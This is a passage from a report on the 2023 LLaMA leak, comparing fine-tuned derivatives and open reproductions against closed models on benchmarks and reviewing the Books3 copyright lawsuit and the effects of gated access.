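| Three months | Tülu mixture | 13B, GSM8K | 14.5 | 40.5 | 26.0 |
| One year | No comparable general-purpose result known | – | – | – | – |

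The one-month figures are reconstructions, because Wang's team trained these models later. The team also used a different set of ShareGPT conversations than the one used for Vicuna, so Vicuna's gain in March may have been smaller.

The first row is empty because nobody had published a result, but somebody with the weights and a suitable processor could have produced one in the first week. Google had released the FLAN v2 tasks before the leak, and training on 100,000 examples from them was enough to raise LLaMA 7B's MMLU score by 13.9 points. At the speed of Meta's original training, two passes through those examples would take less than seven GPU-hours and cost about $13.

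The gap at one year, by contrast, exists because developers of general assistants had a better model to start from after Llama 2 came out in July 2023. Wang's team trained Llama 2 7B on the Tülu mixture, and the resulting model scored 49.2 on MMLU and 37.0 on GSM8K, 4.4 and 12 points more than the LLaMA 1 version trained on the same data. Ivison and colleagues built their next set of models entirely on Llama 2 and its descendants.

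## Mathematics, coding and tool use against closed models

The Tülu models were general assistants, but in 2023 several developers trained models on a single skill. Two of these, both 7B models, beat GPT-4 at a narrowly defined task. In school mathematics and programming, the best LLaMA models came close to some published scores for GPT-3.5 but stayed well behind GPT-4. They mostly failed on tasks that took dozens of steps.

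### Training LLaMA on its own correct solutions

GSM8K comes with 7,473 practice questions, each with a solution written by a person. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on these. More questions would help, but good new ones are hard to write. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, instead collected more solutions to the questions they already had. Their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, works as follows:

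1. Fine-tune LLaMA on the practice questions and their human-written solutions.
2. Have the tuned model write 100 solutions to each practice question, at a temperature of 0.7 so that they vary.
3. Discard every solution that has a wrong final answer or contains a miscalculation, which a Python program can detect.
4. Keep one solution for each different sequence of equations.
5. Add these to the human-written solutions and fine-tune the original LLaMA on the whole collection.

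One problem is to find how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A solution can divide 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiply by 50, or convert 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiply by 12. Both give $10, and the program keeps both in the collection because their equations differ. It drops solutions that use the same equations with different wording, since they add little.

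The method needs only questions with known answers, not a teacher model. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. In one sample from the paper, about enrolment in a German class, the solution counts ten students twice and doesn't account for two who dropped out, but the mistakes happen to cancel out and give the right answer, 19.

On average, about 53 of the 7B model's 100 solutions to each question were correct, but only five of those were distinct. The team therefore also pooled solutions from four models, the 7B and 13B versions of both LLaMA and Llama 2, which gave about 13 distinct solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each size of LLaMA 1 solved. All rows except the second are for a single attempt.

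| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, eight examples in the prompt | 11.0 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 50.9 |
| Untuned, majority vote of 100 | 18.1 | 29.3 | 53.1 | 69.7 |
| Tuned on human-written solutions | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
| Model's own solutions added | 41.7 | 49.1 | 54.5 | – |
| Solutions pooled from four models | 49.3 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

The 7B model gained 38 points, of which 25 came from ordinary tuning, another six from the model's own solutions and nearly eight from the pooled solutions. Since half the models in the pool were versions of Llama 2, the 41.7% score without the pooled solutions is the better measure of what LLaMA 7B could reach without using a newer model's solutions.

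None of this cost much. Yuan and colleagues put ordinary tuning of the 7B model at 0.6 GPU-hours, or $1.20 at $2 per hour, and generating solutions with all four models at about 220 GPU-hours, or $440.

The larger models gained less. On average, 89 of the 33B model's 100 solutions were correct, but fewer than three of those were distinct. The model had largely memorized the human-written solutions, so training on its own output taught it nothing new. With its solutions added to the pool, it scored 57.9% and the 65B model scored 59.7%. Tuning the 65B model on only a quarter of the practice questions gave 50.4%, no better than putting eight examples in the prompt.

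How much these models improved on Meta's results therefore depended heavily on size. The tuned 7B model, with one attempt, beat Meta's voting result for that size by 31 points. The best 65B version, also with one attempt, was still ten points below Meta's voting result. With voting, the 65B model after ordinary tuning scored 69.7%, the same as Meta's result. Tuning had apparently made its first attempt more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve by voting. The highest LLaMA 1 score in the study, 72.6%, came from the 33B model with ordinary tuning and voting.

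GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with five examples in the prompt, though OpenAI had also included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave GPT-3.5 a score of 57.1%, slightly below the best 33B and 65B results, but Wang's team measured 76.0% for ChatGPT on a sample of 200 questions.

WizardMath came closer to GPT-4 in August 2023, when its developers reported 81.6% for a 70B version. They built it on Llama 2, so the result is not evidence about the leaked weights.

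### Goat and long arithmetic

In May 2023, a 7B derivative called Goat beat GPT-4 by a wide margin at arithmetic with large numbers. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, generated about a million calculations with a Python script and used LoRA to train LLaMA on them. The training fits on one 24 GB graphics card. These are the percentages of answers with every digit correct:

| Calculation | GPT-4 | Goat 7B |
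|---|---|---|
| Two-digit × two-digit | 99.4 | 100 |
| Three-digit × three-digit | 30.3 | 97.8 |
| 16-digit + 16-digit | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| 16-digit + eight-digit | 9.4 | 97.1 |
| Six-digit × six-digit | 0.0 | 96.8 |
| 12-digit ÷ six-digit | 0.0 | 89.3 |

Part of the explanation is how the models split numbers into tokens. LLaMA makes every digit a separate token, while GPT-4 groups digits, splitting 74815 into 748 and 15, and 7481 into 748 and 1. The same token therefore stands for 74,800 in one number and 7,480 in the other, which makes it harder to line up the digits of two numbers of different lengths. Liu and Low used the same data to train several other open models that also group digits, and all of them struggled.

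Splitting numbers into digits was enough for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, Goat also had to learn to write out intermediate steps:

397 × 4429 = 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7 = 1,328,700 + 398,610 + 31,003 = 1,758,313

Without such steps, a version trained on products of two four-digit numbers never got one right. Division uses similar steps, subtracting large multiples of the divisor until only a remainder is left. When the researchers put examples of these methods into GPT-4's prompt, it was right more often than with its usual method, so it could gain some of Goat's advantage without training.

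The win had little bearing on mathematics more broadly. To solve a word problem, a model must first work out which calculation to do, and Goat was trained only to do the calculation. GSM8K also uses mostly small numbers, with which GPT-4 rarely made mistakes. Yuan's team describes a tuned LLaMA that read a 150% rise in a house's value as 15%, an error that better long multiplication would not have prevented. Liu and Low thought their training might improve other models' answers to word problems, but they did not test this.

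Even in arithmetic, Goat was more limited than an ordinary calculator program. It handled only whole numbers, and its accuracy at addition fell gradually as numbers grew beyond the 16 digits it had trained on.

### Coding

In March 2023, the developer Sahil Chaudhary released Code Alpaca, which applied Stanford's Alpaca procedure to programming tasks. He trained LLaMA on 20,000 requests and answers generated by an OpenAI model. When Wang's team later tuned the 13B model on this dataset, its HumanEval score with ten attempts rose from 28.6% to 34.2%. Tuning it on Alpaca's general requests with answers from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, raised the score slightly more, to 36.6%.

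The best-known single-attempt score for a LLaMA 1 derivative is probably the 37.8% that WizardLM's developers reported for their 30B model. That is 16 points above Meta's score for the untuned model of that size, but less than half the untuned 65B model's score with a hundred attempts.

OpenAI reported 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Both may have improved by August, when WizardLM's developers measured 72.5% for ChatGPT and 82.0% for GPT-4.

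The strongest open coding models of 2023 all started from other weights:

| Model | Released | Base | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 30B | June 2023 | LLaMA 1 | 37.8 |
| WizardCoder 15B | June 2023 | StarCoder | 57.3 |
| Code Llama – Python 34B | August 2023 | Llama 2 | 53.7 |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | August 2023 | Code Llama – Python | 73.2 |

WizardCoder 15B is the most useful comparison because it came from the same group as WizardLM. The group used Evol-Instruct to make Code Alpaca's examples harder, then trained StarCoder on them. The model had half as many parameters as WizardLM 30B but scored almost 20 points higher. Some of that lead must come from training only on code, but StarCoder already solved about 34% of the problems before tuning, more than any untuned LLaMA.

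The difference between the bases came from the amount of code in their training data. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on about 63 billion tokens of GitHub code. StarCoder's developers trained it on about a trillion tokens, nearly all of them code, and Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, also mostly code. Fine-tuning LLaMA on 20,000 short examples could not make up for this difference.

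### Single calls and chains of calls

A language model can do more if it can operate other software. It usually does this through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests something from another. To get the weather in Paris, for instance, a model has to name the right function and give the city in the format the function expects.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to write API calls for 1,645 machine-learning models in three public collections. GPT-4 generated ten requests for each model from its documentation, such as identifying the objects in a photo. Gorilla had to answer each request with one call, and a program checked whether the function and its essential settings matched an entry in the database. A call that matched no entry counted as a hallucination.

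The table gives the percentage of correct calls, first when the model had only the request and then when the prompt also included the right page of documentation.

| | Torch Hub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request only** | | | |
| LLaMA 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Gorilla 7B | 59.1 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| **With the right documentation** | | | |
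| LLaMA 7B | 16.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 85.1 | 55.9 |
| Gorilla 7B | 67.2 | 91.3 | 94.2 |

Gorilla's large lead in the upper half mostly reflects its training data. The test requests were new, but they came from the same collections of functions as its training examples, while OpenAI's models had to recall those functions from memory. When every model was given the right page of documentation, Gorilla and GPT-3.5 scored within two points of each other on all three collections. Training still enabled a 7B model to use documentation as well as GPT-3.5 did, which untuned LLaMA could not do.

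In practice, a program first has to find the right documentation page. Patil and colleagues found that Gorilla's scores fell to 40%, 17% and 42% when a simple keyword search chose the page. The version trained with documentation got no calls right without it.

ToolLLaMA, from a group led by Tsinghua University, could make several API calls to complete one request. Its developers collected 16,464 working APIs from a commercial marketplace and had ChatGPT write requests that needed one or more of them. ChatGPT then solved the requests step by step, calling the real services and reading their replies. The developers trained a 7B model on 126,486 of these solutions (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *ToolLLM*). It completed 66.7% of the test requests, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4.

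The 66.7% belongs to a model that Qin's team built on Llama 2 7B, not LLaMA 1. The team had also released an earlier LoRA version, which its Hugging Face account, ToolBench, lists as based on LLaMA 7B and last updated on 28 July 2023. No comparable score is known for that version. ToolBench also lists Llama 2 7B as the base of a release from August.

Much of the success came from the search procedure. A model normally takes one action after another, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Qin and colleagues let the model abandon a failing approach, go back and try another. This raised ChatGPT's completion rate from 40.2% to 64.8%, and ToolLLaMA's from 29.0% to 66.7%. ChatGPT also judged whether each request had succeeded. It agreed with human judges 87% of the time, so small differences between models are uncertain.

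Alpaca and Vicuna completed none of the requests, with or without the search. Learning to chat had evidently not taught them to use tools.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the broadest test of multi-step work that year, tested 27 models in eight simulated or real computing environments. In each, the model writes a thought and an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of turns. Tasks include counting the users on a Linux computer, querying a database, buying a product from an online shop and putting a pan on a table in a text-based house. There is also a card game in which two teams of fish battle, and a set of puzzles in which the model must reconstruct a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions.

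The table shows three of the larger LLaMA 1 derivatives in the test, Vicuna 33B, Guanaco 65B and WizardLM 30B. It leaves out Guanaco 33B, which had a lower overall score (0.39) than all three. The second column gives the estimated number of turns for one problem.

| Environment | Turns | Vicuna 33B | Guanaco 65B | WizardLM 30B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 5 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 12.7 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
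| Online shopping | 5 | 23.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Operating system | 8 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 42.4 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) | 15 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 25.9 | 58.8 |
| Puzzles | 25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 16.6 |
| Card game | 30 | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.7 | 74.5 |
| Household tasks | 35 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 78.0 |
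| Overall | | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 2.32 | 4.01 |

The overall score is a model's result in each environment divided by the average result of all 27 models there, averaged over the eight environments. An average model scores 1, so Vicuna 33B did worse than average. It got less than a third of GPT-3.5's score, although it had reached 90% of GPT-3.5's score on MT-Bench.

The most common reason for an unfinished task was running out of turns, often because the model kept repeating itself. Running out of turns ended 82.5% of the puzzles and 67.9% of the knowledge-graph problems. In the database environment, 53.3% of attempts failed because the model ignored the required format. In the household tasks, 64.1% ended when the model chose an action that wasn't available. These figures combine all 27 models, so the mix of failures among the LLaMA derivatives may have differed.

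Three quarters of the attempts at operating-system tasks ended normally, but the average success rate on these tasks was only 10.8%.

The scores for individual environments are rough, since the card game had only 20 test problems and the household tasks had 50. Some of the low scores could also come from the models' short context window rather than poor planning. Liu and colleagues kept up to about 3,500 tokens of each exchange, by their own method of counting, while Meta had trained LLaMA 1 on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens.

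### Why longer tasks widened the gap

The table compares the best LLaMA 1 results with those of the closed models. Where testers published two quite different scores for a closed model, it lists both.

| Ability | Untuned LLaMA | Best derivative | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit multiplication | – | 96.8 (Goat 7B) | – | 0.0 |
| One API call, with documentation (TensorFlow Hub) | 12.6 (7B) | 94.2 (Gorilla 7B) | 95.0 | 55.9 |
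| School mathematics (GSM8K, one attempt) | 50.9 (65B) | 59.7 (65B, tuned by Yuan's team) | 57.1 or 76.0 | 92.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval, one attempt) | 21.7 (33B) | 37.8 (WizardLM 30B) | 48.1 or 72.5 | 67.0 or 82.0 |
| Multi-step tasks (AgentBench overall) | – | 0.73 (Vicuna 33B) | 2.32 | 4.01 |

Goat and Gorilla did well partly because their developers had picked tasks at which GPT-4 was weak. These tasks also suit fine-tuning because the requests vary little, every answer has the same form, and a program can generate or check the examples. The training data can therefore cover most of what is on the test. Word problems and programming exercises vary much more and depend on abilities that come mainly from the base model.

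Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If a model has the same chance p of choosing correctly at each step and any mistake fails the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time completes 95% of five-step tasks, and one that is right 95% of the time completes 77%. With 30 steps, the first model completes 74% and the second 21%. In real tasks, a model can sometimes notice a mistake and recover, but weak models were bad at this too, as their repeated actions show.

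AgentBench's results fit this explanation. The best of the three LLaMA 1 models got between 34% and 46% of GPT-4's score in the four environments that took ten turns or fewer, and between 5% and 22% in the four longer ones. The environments also differ in other ways, so length can't be the only cause.

Another likely cause is that the three models' developers had trained them mainly on conversations and single requests, with no specialized training in multi-step tasks. ToolLLaMA succeeded where Alpaca and Vicuna completed nothing, which suggests that a few thousand dollars' worth of suitable examples might have helped a great deal, at least with API calls. A better base model alone did not close the gap, since the highest AgentBench score among the open models, 0.96 from a 34B Code Llama, was less than half of GPT-3.5's.

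## Open copies of LLaMA's training

Every derivative described so far was built on weights that Meta had licensed for research only. A company that wanted to sell a product needed a base model without that restriction, and in the spring of 2023 several groups tried to train one from Meta's published description. Such a copy can match LLaMA's abilities, but its weights will be different because they depend on the random values training starts from and the order of the texts. Deltas and LoRA adapters made for LLaMA therefore don't work with a copy, and developers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base.

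### What Meta's paper supplied

Reproducing a model takes data, a training program, computing time and hyperparameters, which are the settings a developer chooses before training. Meta gave the most detail about the hyperparameters. Touvron and colleagues listed the number and width of the layers, the batch size of 4 million tokens, the peak learning rate for each model and the schedule for lowering it. They did not publish their training program, but open programs for similar models already existed.

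The data was the hardest part of LLaMA's training to reproduce, because Meta did not release the cleaned text. The LLaMA paper gives each source's share of the mixture and about a paragraph on how Meta cleaned that source.

### RedPajama

In April 2023 the American company Together and several research groups published RedPajama, an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's training text. The paper *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) later described how they did it. The distinct token counts in the third column of the table are calculated from figures in Meta's paper. For example, books made up 4.5% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 63 billion, and Meta went through the books 2.23 times, so they contained about 28 billion distinct tokens.

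| Source | Share of LLaMA's training | Distinct tokens in LLaMA's data | Tokens in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 853 billion | 878 billion |
| C4 | 15% | 198 billion | 175 billion |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 98 billion | 59 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 26 billion | 24 billion |
| Books | 4.5% | 28 billion | 26 billion |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 33 billion | 28 billion |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 27 billion | 20 billion |
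| Total | 100% | 1,263 billion | 1,210 billion |

Code has the largest relative shortfall, but this may not have mattered, because a 7B model trained on a trillion tokens in Meta's proportions needs only 45 billion tokens from GitHub.

The totals in the first row are similar partly by design, so they don't show that the text itself is similar. Meta filtered Common Crawl with a program trained to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, but its paper doesn't give the details of that program. Weber and colleagues trained their own on 300,000 such pages, then set its cutoff to keep about as much text as Meta had.

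Meta said only that it had used five crawls from between 2017 and 2020, so they also had to choose which ones to use. They took one from each year from 2019 to 2023, three of which fall outside Meta's range. They also had to guess the exact rules for discarding bad GitHub files, and settled on limits such as an average line length of 100 characters.

To test the data, the team trained 3B and 7B models called RedPajama-INCITE on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The 7B run used 3,072 V100 processors and a trillion tokens. V100s lack a 16-bit number format that modern training uses to represent very small and very large values. The team therefore had to use an older format and a peak learning rate of 0.00012, instead of Meta's 0.0003, to keep training stable. The models were trained on a recreation of LLaMA's data, but their design followed GPT-NeoX, an earlier open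 model.

The 7B model averaged 43.1 on the 16 core tests of HELM, Stanford's testing program, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA 7B. Weber and colleagues wrote that their model lagged only on tests scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers. In their own figures, it trailed by about ten points on the four tests that appear to be of this kind, but also by more than two points on the other twelve. They blamed the number format and the guesses about the data, but one training run can't separate the two causes.

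An instruction-tuned version averaged 49.2, higher than LLaMA 7B, but its whole lead came from two tests of ranking search results. On the other 14 tests it scored slightly lower, even though LLaMA had received no tuning.

### OpenLLaMA

OpenLLaMA was a closer copy. Its developers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, had both worked on Koala. In late May, while the two were still training OpenLLaMA, the Koala team published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which concluded that open developers needed better base models more than extra chat data. Geng and Liu trained on RedPajama's text, using Google's TPU v4 processors, but kept LLaMA's architecture and hyperparameters, according to PromptLayer's *OpenLLaMA 13B*. Software written for LLaMA could therefore run OpenLLaMA. Its Apache 2.0 licence allowed commercial use.

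The code repository dates from 28 April 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the developers published unfinished versions while training continued. At one point OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* offered finished 3B and 7B models, each trained on a trillion tokens, and an unfinished 13B model trained on 600 billion. Featherless' *openlm-research/open_llama_7b* (2023) dates the 7B model to 7 June. The complete 13B model was out by 19 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023).

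The developers ran the same tests on their models and Meta's. OpenLLaMA 7B and LLaMA 7B both averaged 55%, and the two 13B models both averaged 57%. They left out two tests on which their models did unusually well, because they suspected that the training data included material from those tests.

A copy could match LLaMA's average on these tests and still know noticeably less, because the tests mostly covered reading and common sense and barely distinguished a 7B model from a 13B one. LLaMA 13B beat LLaMA 7B by two points on them, compared with almost 12 on MMLU.

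OpenLLaMA was clearly worse at code, at least at first. Its tokenizer merged consecutive spaces into one. This does little harm to ordinary prose, but Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together. A line inside a loop might begin with four spaces, and a line inside a condition within that loop with eight. After merging, both begin with one, so the indentation no longer shows which lines depend on the condition. The developers acknowledged that the tokenizer was unsuitable for code and promised a model that would handle it.

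Version 2 followed in July. Its training data combined parts of RedPajama with text collected for Falcon and StarCoder, according to SourcePulse's *open_llama*. This made it more useful to programmers but a less faithful copy of LLaMA, because it no longer followed Meta's data mixture.

### Amber

Amber, a 7B model with LLaMA's architecture, came out in December 2023. LLM360, a project of two AI companies and a university in Abu Dhabi, trained it on about 1.3 trillion tokens, partly from RedPajama. By then Llama 2 was available for most commercial uses, so another model of LLaMA's size had little practical value as an assistant.

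LLM360 published 360 saved versions of Amber from different stages of training, along with the training data in the order the model processed it. This let researchers find roughly when Amber learned to do something and look up the data it was processing at the time, which nobody outside Meta can do with LLaMA.

### MPT and Falcon

Some open models released in the same months did not copy LLaMA's training. MosaicML, an American company, released MPT-7B on 5 May 2023 after training it on a trillion tokens from its own mixture of data. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B and a 7B version in late May, trained mainly on web pages that the developers had filtered themselves.

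Weber and colleagues tested the 7B models together, both on HELM and with EleutherAI's program. With EleutherAI's program, LLaMA scored only 52.5% on ARC-easy, compared with the 72.8% Meta had reported, but its scores on most of the other tests the two teams shared were close to Meta's. The third column therefore leaves out ARC-easy and averages the other seven tests.

| Untuned model | HELM average | Seven other tests | MMLU, by HELM |
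|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 47.2 | 71.1 | 34.5 |
| MPT-7B | 44.4 | 71.1 | 29.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 44.1 | 71.7 | 28.5 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 43.1 | 68.8 | 32.3 |

Including ARC-easy would have tied RedPajama-INCITE with LLaMA at 68.8, letting one odd score hide a gap of more than two points. MPT and Falcon equalled LLaMA on the seven tests but did worse than RedPajama-INCITE on MMLU. RedPajama's imitation of Meta's data mixture may have helped on MMLU, though these small models all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

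### How close, how soon and at what cost

At 7B, the open copies scored within a few points of LLaMA on general tests. OpenLLaMA was the only copy at 13B, and the evidence for it comes from its own developers. No open copy of the 33B or 65B model seems to exist. The nearest substitute for the 33B was Falcon-40B, which scored less than three points below it on MMLU, as measured with the original test program.

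| Model | Relation to LLaMA | Released | Time after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 7B, unfinished | Copy | By 5 May 2023 | 2 months |
| MPT-7B | Independent | 5 May 2023 | 2 months |
| Falcon-40B | Independent | Late May 2023 | Almost 3 months |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Copy | 7 June 2023 | 3 months |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Copy of the data | June 2023 | 3 months |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | Copy | By 19 June 2023 | 3½ months |
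| Amber 7B | Later copy | December 2023 | 9 months |

A company or a well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat LLaMA's training. Meta used 82,432 GPU-hours for the 7B model, which would cost about $165,000 at the March 2023 price of $2 per GPU-hour, $82,000 at half that price and $330,000 at double. The estimate is realistic, since MosaicML put the cost of training MPT-7B on the same number of tokens at about $200,000. The same calculation gives just over $1 million for the 33B model.

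Anyone who copied LLaMA's training from the paper could also skip much of the experimentation needed to work out the recipe. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing LLaMA took 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, 3.4 times what the four final runs used.

Outside organizations provided some of the computing used to train the copies. RedPajama's team had time on a government supercomputer, and Stability AI provided computing resources for the 13B model in *OpenLLaMA* (Geng and Liu, 2023). A 65B copy would have needed a much larger donation, and there was little reason to train one after Meta released the 70B Llama 2 for free in July 2023. Without the leak, businesses would probably still have had a usable 7B base model by June 2023, though not one as good as LLaMA 65B.

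### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

Books3, one part of Meta's mixture, became harder to copy legally. Shawwn's compilation held nearly 200,000 books, many under copyright. RedPajama originally included it, and the 26 billion book tokens in the table evidently do too. Weber and colleagues later removed it "due to copyright issues", leaving only the books from Project Gutenberg, whose copyrights have expired. Books3's host took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

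Anyone who trained a copy on the reduced dataset therefore used far fewer modern books. This may have affected MMLU scores most. Touvron and colleagues suspected that LLaMA trailed Chinchilla and PaLM on that test because it had trained on too few books and academic papers.

The legal risk of keeping Books3 was large compared with the cost of training. United States law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement, according to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026). If only a tenth of the books qualified, minimum damages would be about $15 million, some 90 times the cost of training a 7B model.

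Authors including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta in 2023. That November, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim except the one about copying their books to train LLaMA, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) states that Books3 was the only training data source for LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 that contained the disputed works.

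In that order, dated 25 June 2025, Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on books by the thirteen authors then in the case was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. He called both arguments "clear losers" because Llama could not output enough of their text to matter and authors have no legal right to a market in licences for AI training.

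The judge thought a third argument might have won. A model trained on novels can produce any number of competing novels, which could reduce sales of the originals without copying a sentence from them. But the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that this was happening to their books. Meta's use of pirate libraries to get books did not "move the needle", according to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

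The ruling gives little protection to anyone else who trains on Books3. It binds only those thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that such training without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. In June 2026 the authors asked him to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).

The rest of the case concerns how Meta got its books. Meta downloaded pirate libraries by torrent, which normally involves uploading too, and the authors say Meta distributed their books this way. In March 2026 the court let them add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Meta replies that uploading is inherent to using torrents and that the fair-use defence covers it. But Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle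 Meta’s Seeding Defense* that one of Meta's engineers had written a script to prevent some of the uploading.

This dispute has less to do with LLaMA 1 than the first one did. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Meta downloaded the pirate library LibGen in October 2022 but did not decide to train on it until spring 2023, after releasing LLaMA.

The case was still in evidence-gathering in the autumn of 2026. On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who had helped decide to download the libraries or to use torrents. By 3 November, Chhabria had removed the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner as interim counsel for the proposed class of authors, months after criticizing how long the firm had taken to add the new claim, according to Weld (2026), in *Judge Removes Boies Schiller As Class Counsel In AI Case*.

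## What the leak added to Meta's gated access

Until the first open reproductions of LLaMA appeared, about two months after the leak, people whom Meta had not approved could get a model of this quality only by downloading the leaked files. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared those files with the official ones and confirmed that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The leak therefore gave more people access to LLaMA without making it more capable. Its importance depends on what those people did that approved researchers would not have done.

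### Three alternatives

Meta could have published only its paper and kept the weights. It could have shared the weights with approved researchers, as it did, but without a leak. Or it could have let everyone download them from the start. The table compares these alternatives with what happened, showing the first good 7B model each group could have used in each case. MPT-7B is the independent model that MosaicML released on 5 May 2023 for commercial and private use.

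| | Approved researchers | Other people, for private use | Companies selling a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | MPT-7B, 5 May | MPT-7B, 5 May | MPT-7B, 5 May |
| Gated release, no leak | LLaMA, from 24 February | MPT-7B, 5 May | MPT-7B, 5 May |
| What happened | LLaMA, from 24 February | LLaMA, 3 March | MPT-7B, 5 May |
| Open release | LLaMA, 24 February | LLaMA, 24 February | LLaMA, 24 February, if the licence allowed it |

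The leak gave private users a good 7B model nine weeks earlier than they would have had one under gated access alone. It gave companies nothing they could lawfully sell, because Meta's licence still allowed only non-commercial research. An open release would have reached private users just a week sooner than the leak did, but developers would not have needed to publish deltas.

What happened differs much more from no release at all than from gated access without a leak, but the larger difference includes everything that approved researchers did with Meta's permission. Critics and defenders of the leak often attributed that work to the leak.

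### How many people Meta approved

The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon received more than 100,000 requests for access. Meta gave the same figure for requests when it announced Llama 2. These numbers don't give an approval rate, because Meta may have approved more people later. Some applicants may also have heard of LLaMA only because of the leak. In June 2023, two senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, but no public answer is known.

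With thousands of recipients, a leak was likely eventually. Suppose each of 4,000 people had the same chance p of leaking the files within a year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaked them would be (1 − p)^4000. If p were one in 1,000, that chance would be about 2%. For Meta to have an even chance of avoiding a leak that year, p would have to be about one in 5,800.

Real recipients differ, and the largest version of OPT is an apparent counterexample. Meta had offered it to researchers on request since 2022, with no known leak. But it had 175 billion parameters and was generally weaker than LLaMA, so few outsiders could run it or had much reason to want it.

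Even without the torrent, approved copies would have spread, for instance within research groups. In June 2023, LMSYS published complete Vicuna weights, so anyone could get a tuned LLaMA without Meta's files. LMSYS might have been more careful if LLaMA had still been private.

### Which derivatives needed the torrent

The last column of the next table shows whether the developers would have needed leaked files to build their model. Only the answers for LLaVA and LIMA are based on direct evidence. The others are inferred from whether the developers met Meta's access criteria, which covered academic researchers and industrial research laboratories. A dash means there is no known statement about the source of the weights.

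| Date in 2023 | Derivative | Maker | Stated source of the weights | Needed the torrent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca | Stanford University | Thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA | Probably not |
| March | Alpaca-LoRA | Eric Wang, a former Stanford student | – | Unclear |
| March | GPT4All | Nomic AI, a company | – | Unclear |
| 30 March | Vicuna | Developers from five universities | – | Probably not |
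| April | LLaVA | University and company researchers | Meta's LLaMA team | No |
| April | WizardLM | Microsoft and Peking University | – | Probably not |
| April | OpenAssistant | Volunteer project | – | Unclear |
| May | LIMA | Mostly Meta researchers | Meta's own model | No |
| May | Guanaco | University researchers | – | Probably not |
| June | Orca | Microsoft | – | Probably not |
| June | Tülu | Research institute and university | – | Probably not |
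| June | SuperHOT | kaiokendev, a hobbyist | – | Probably |
| June | airoboros 65B | jondurbin, an independent developer | – | Probably |
| Mid-2023 | Nous-Hermes | Nous Research, an online group | – | Probably |

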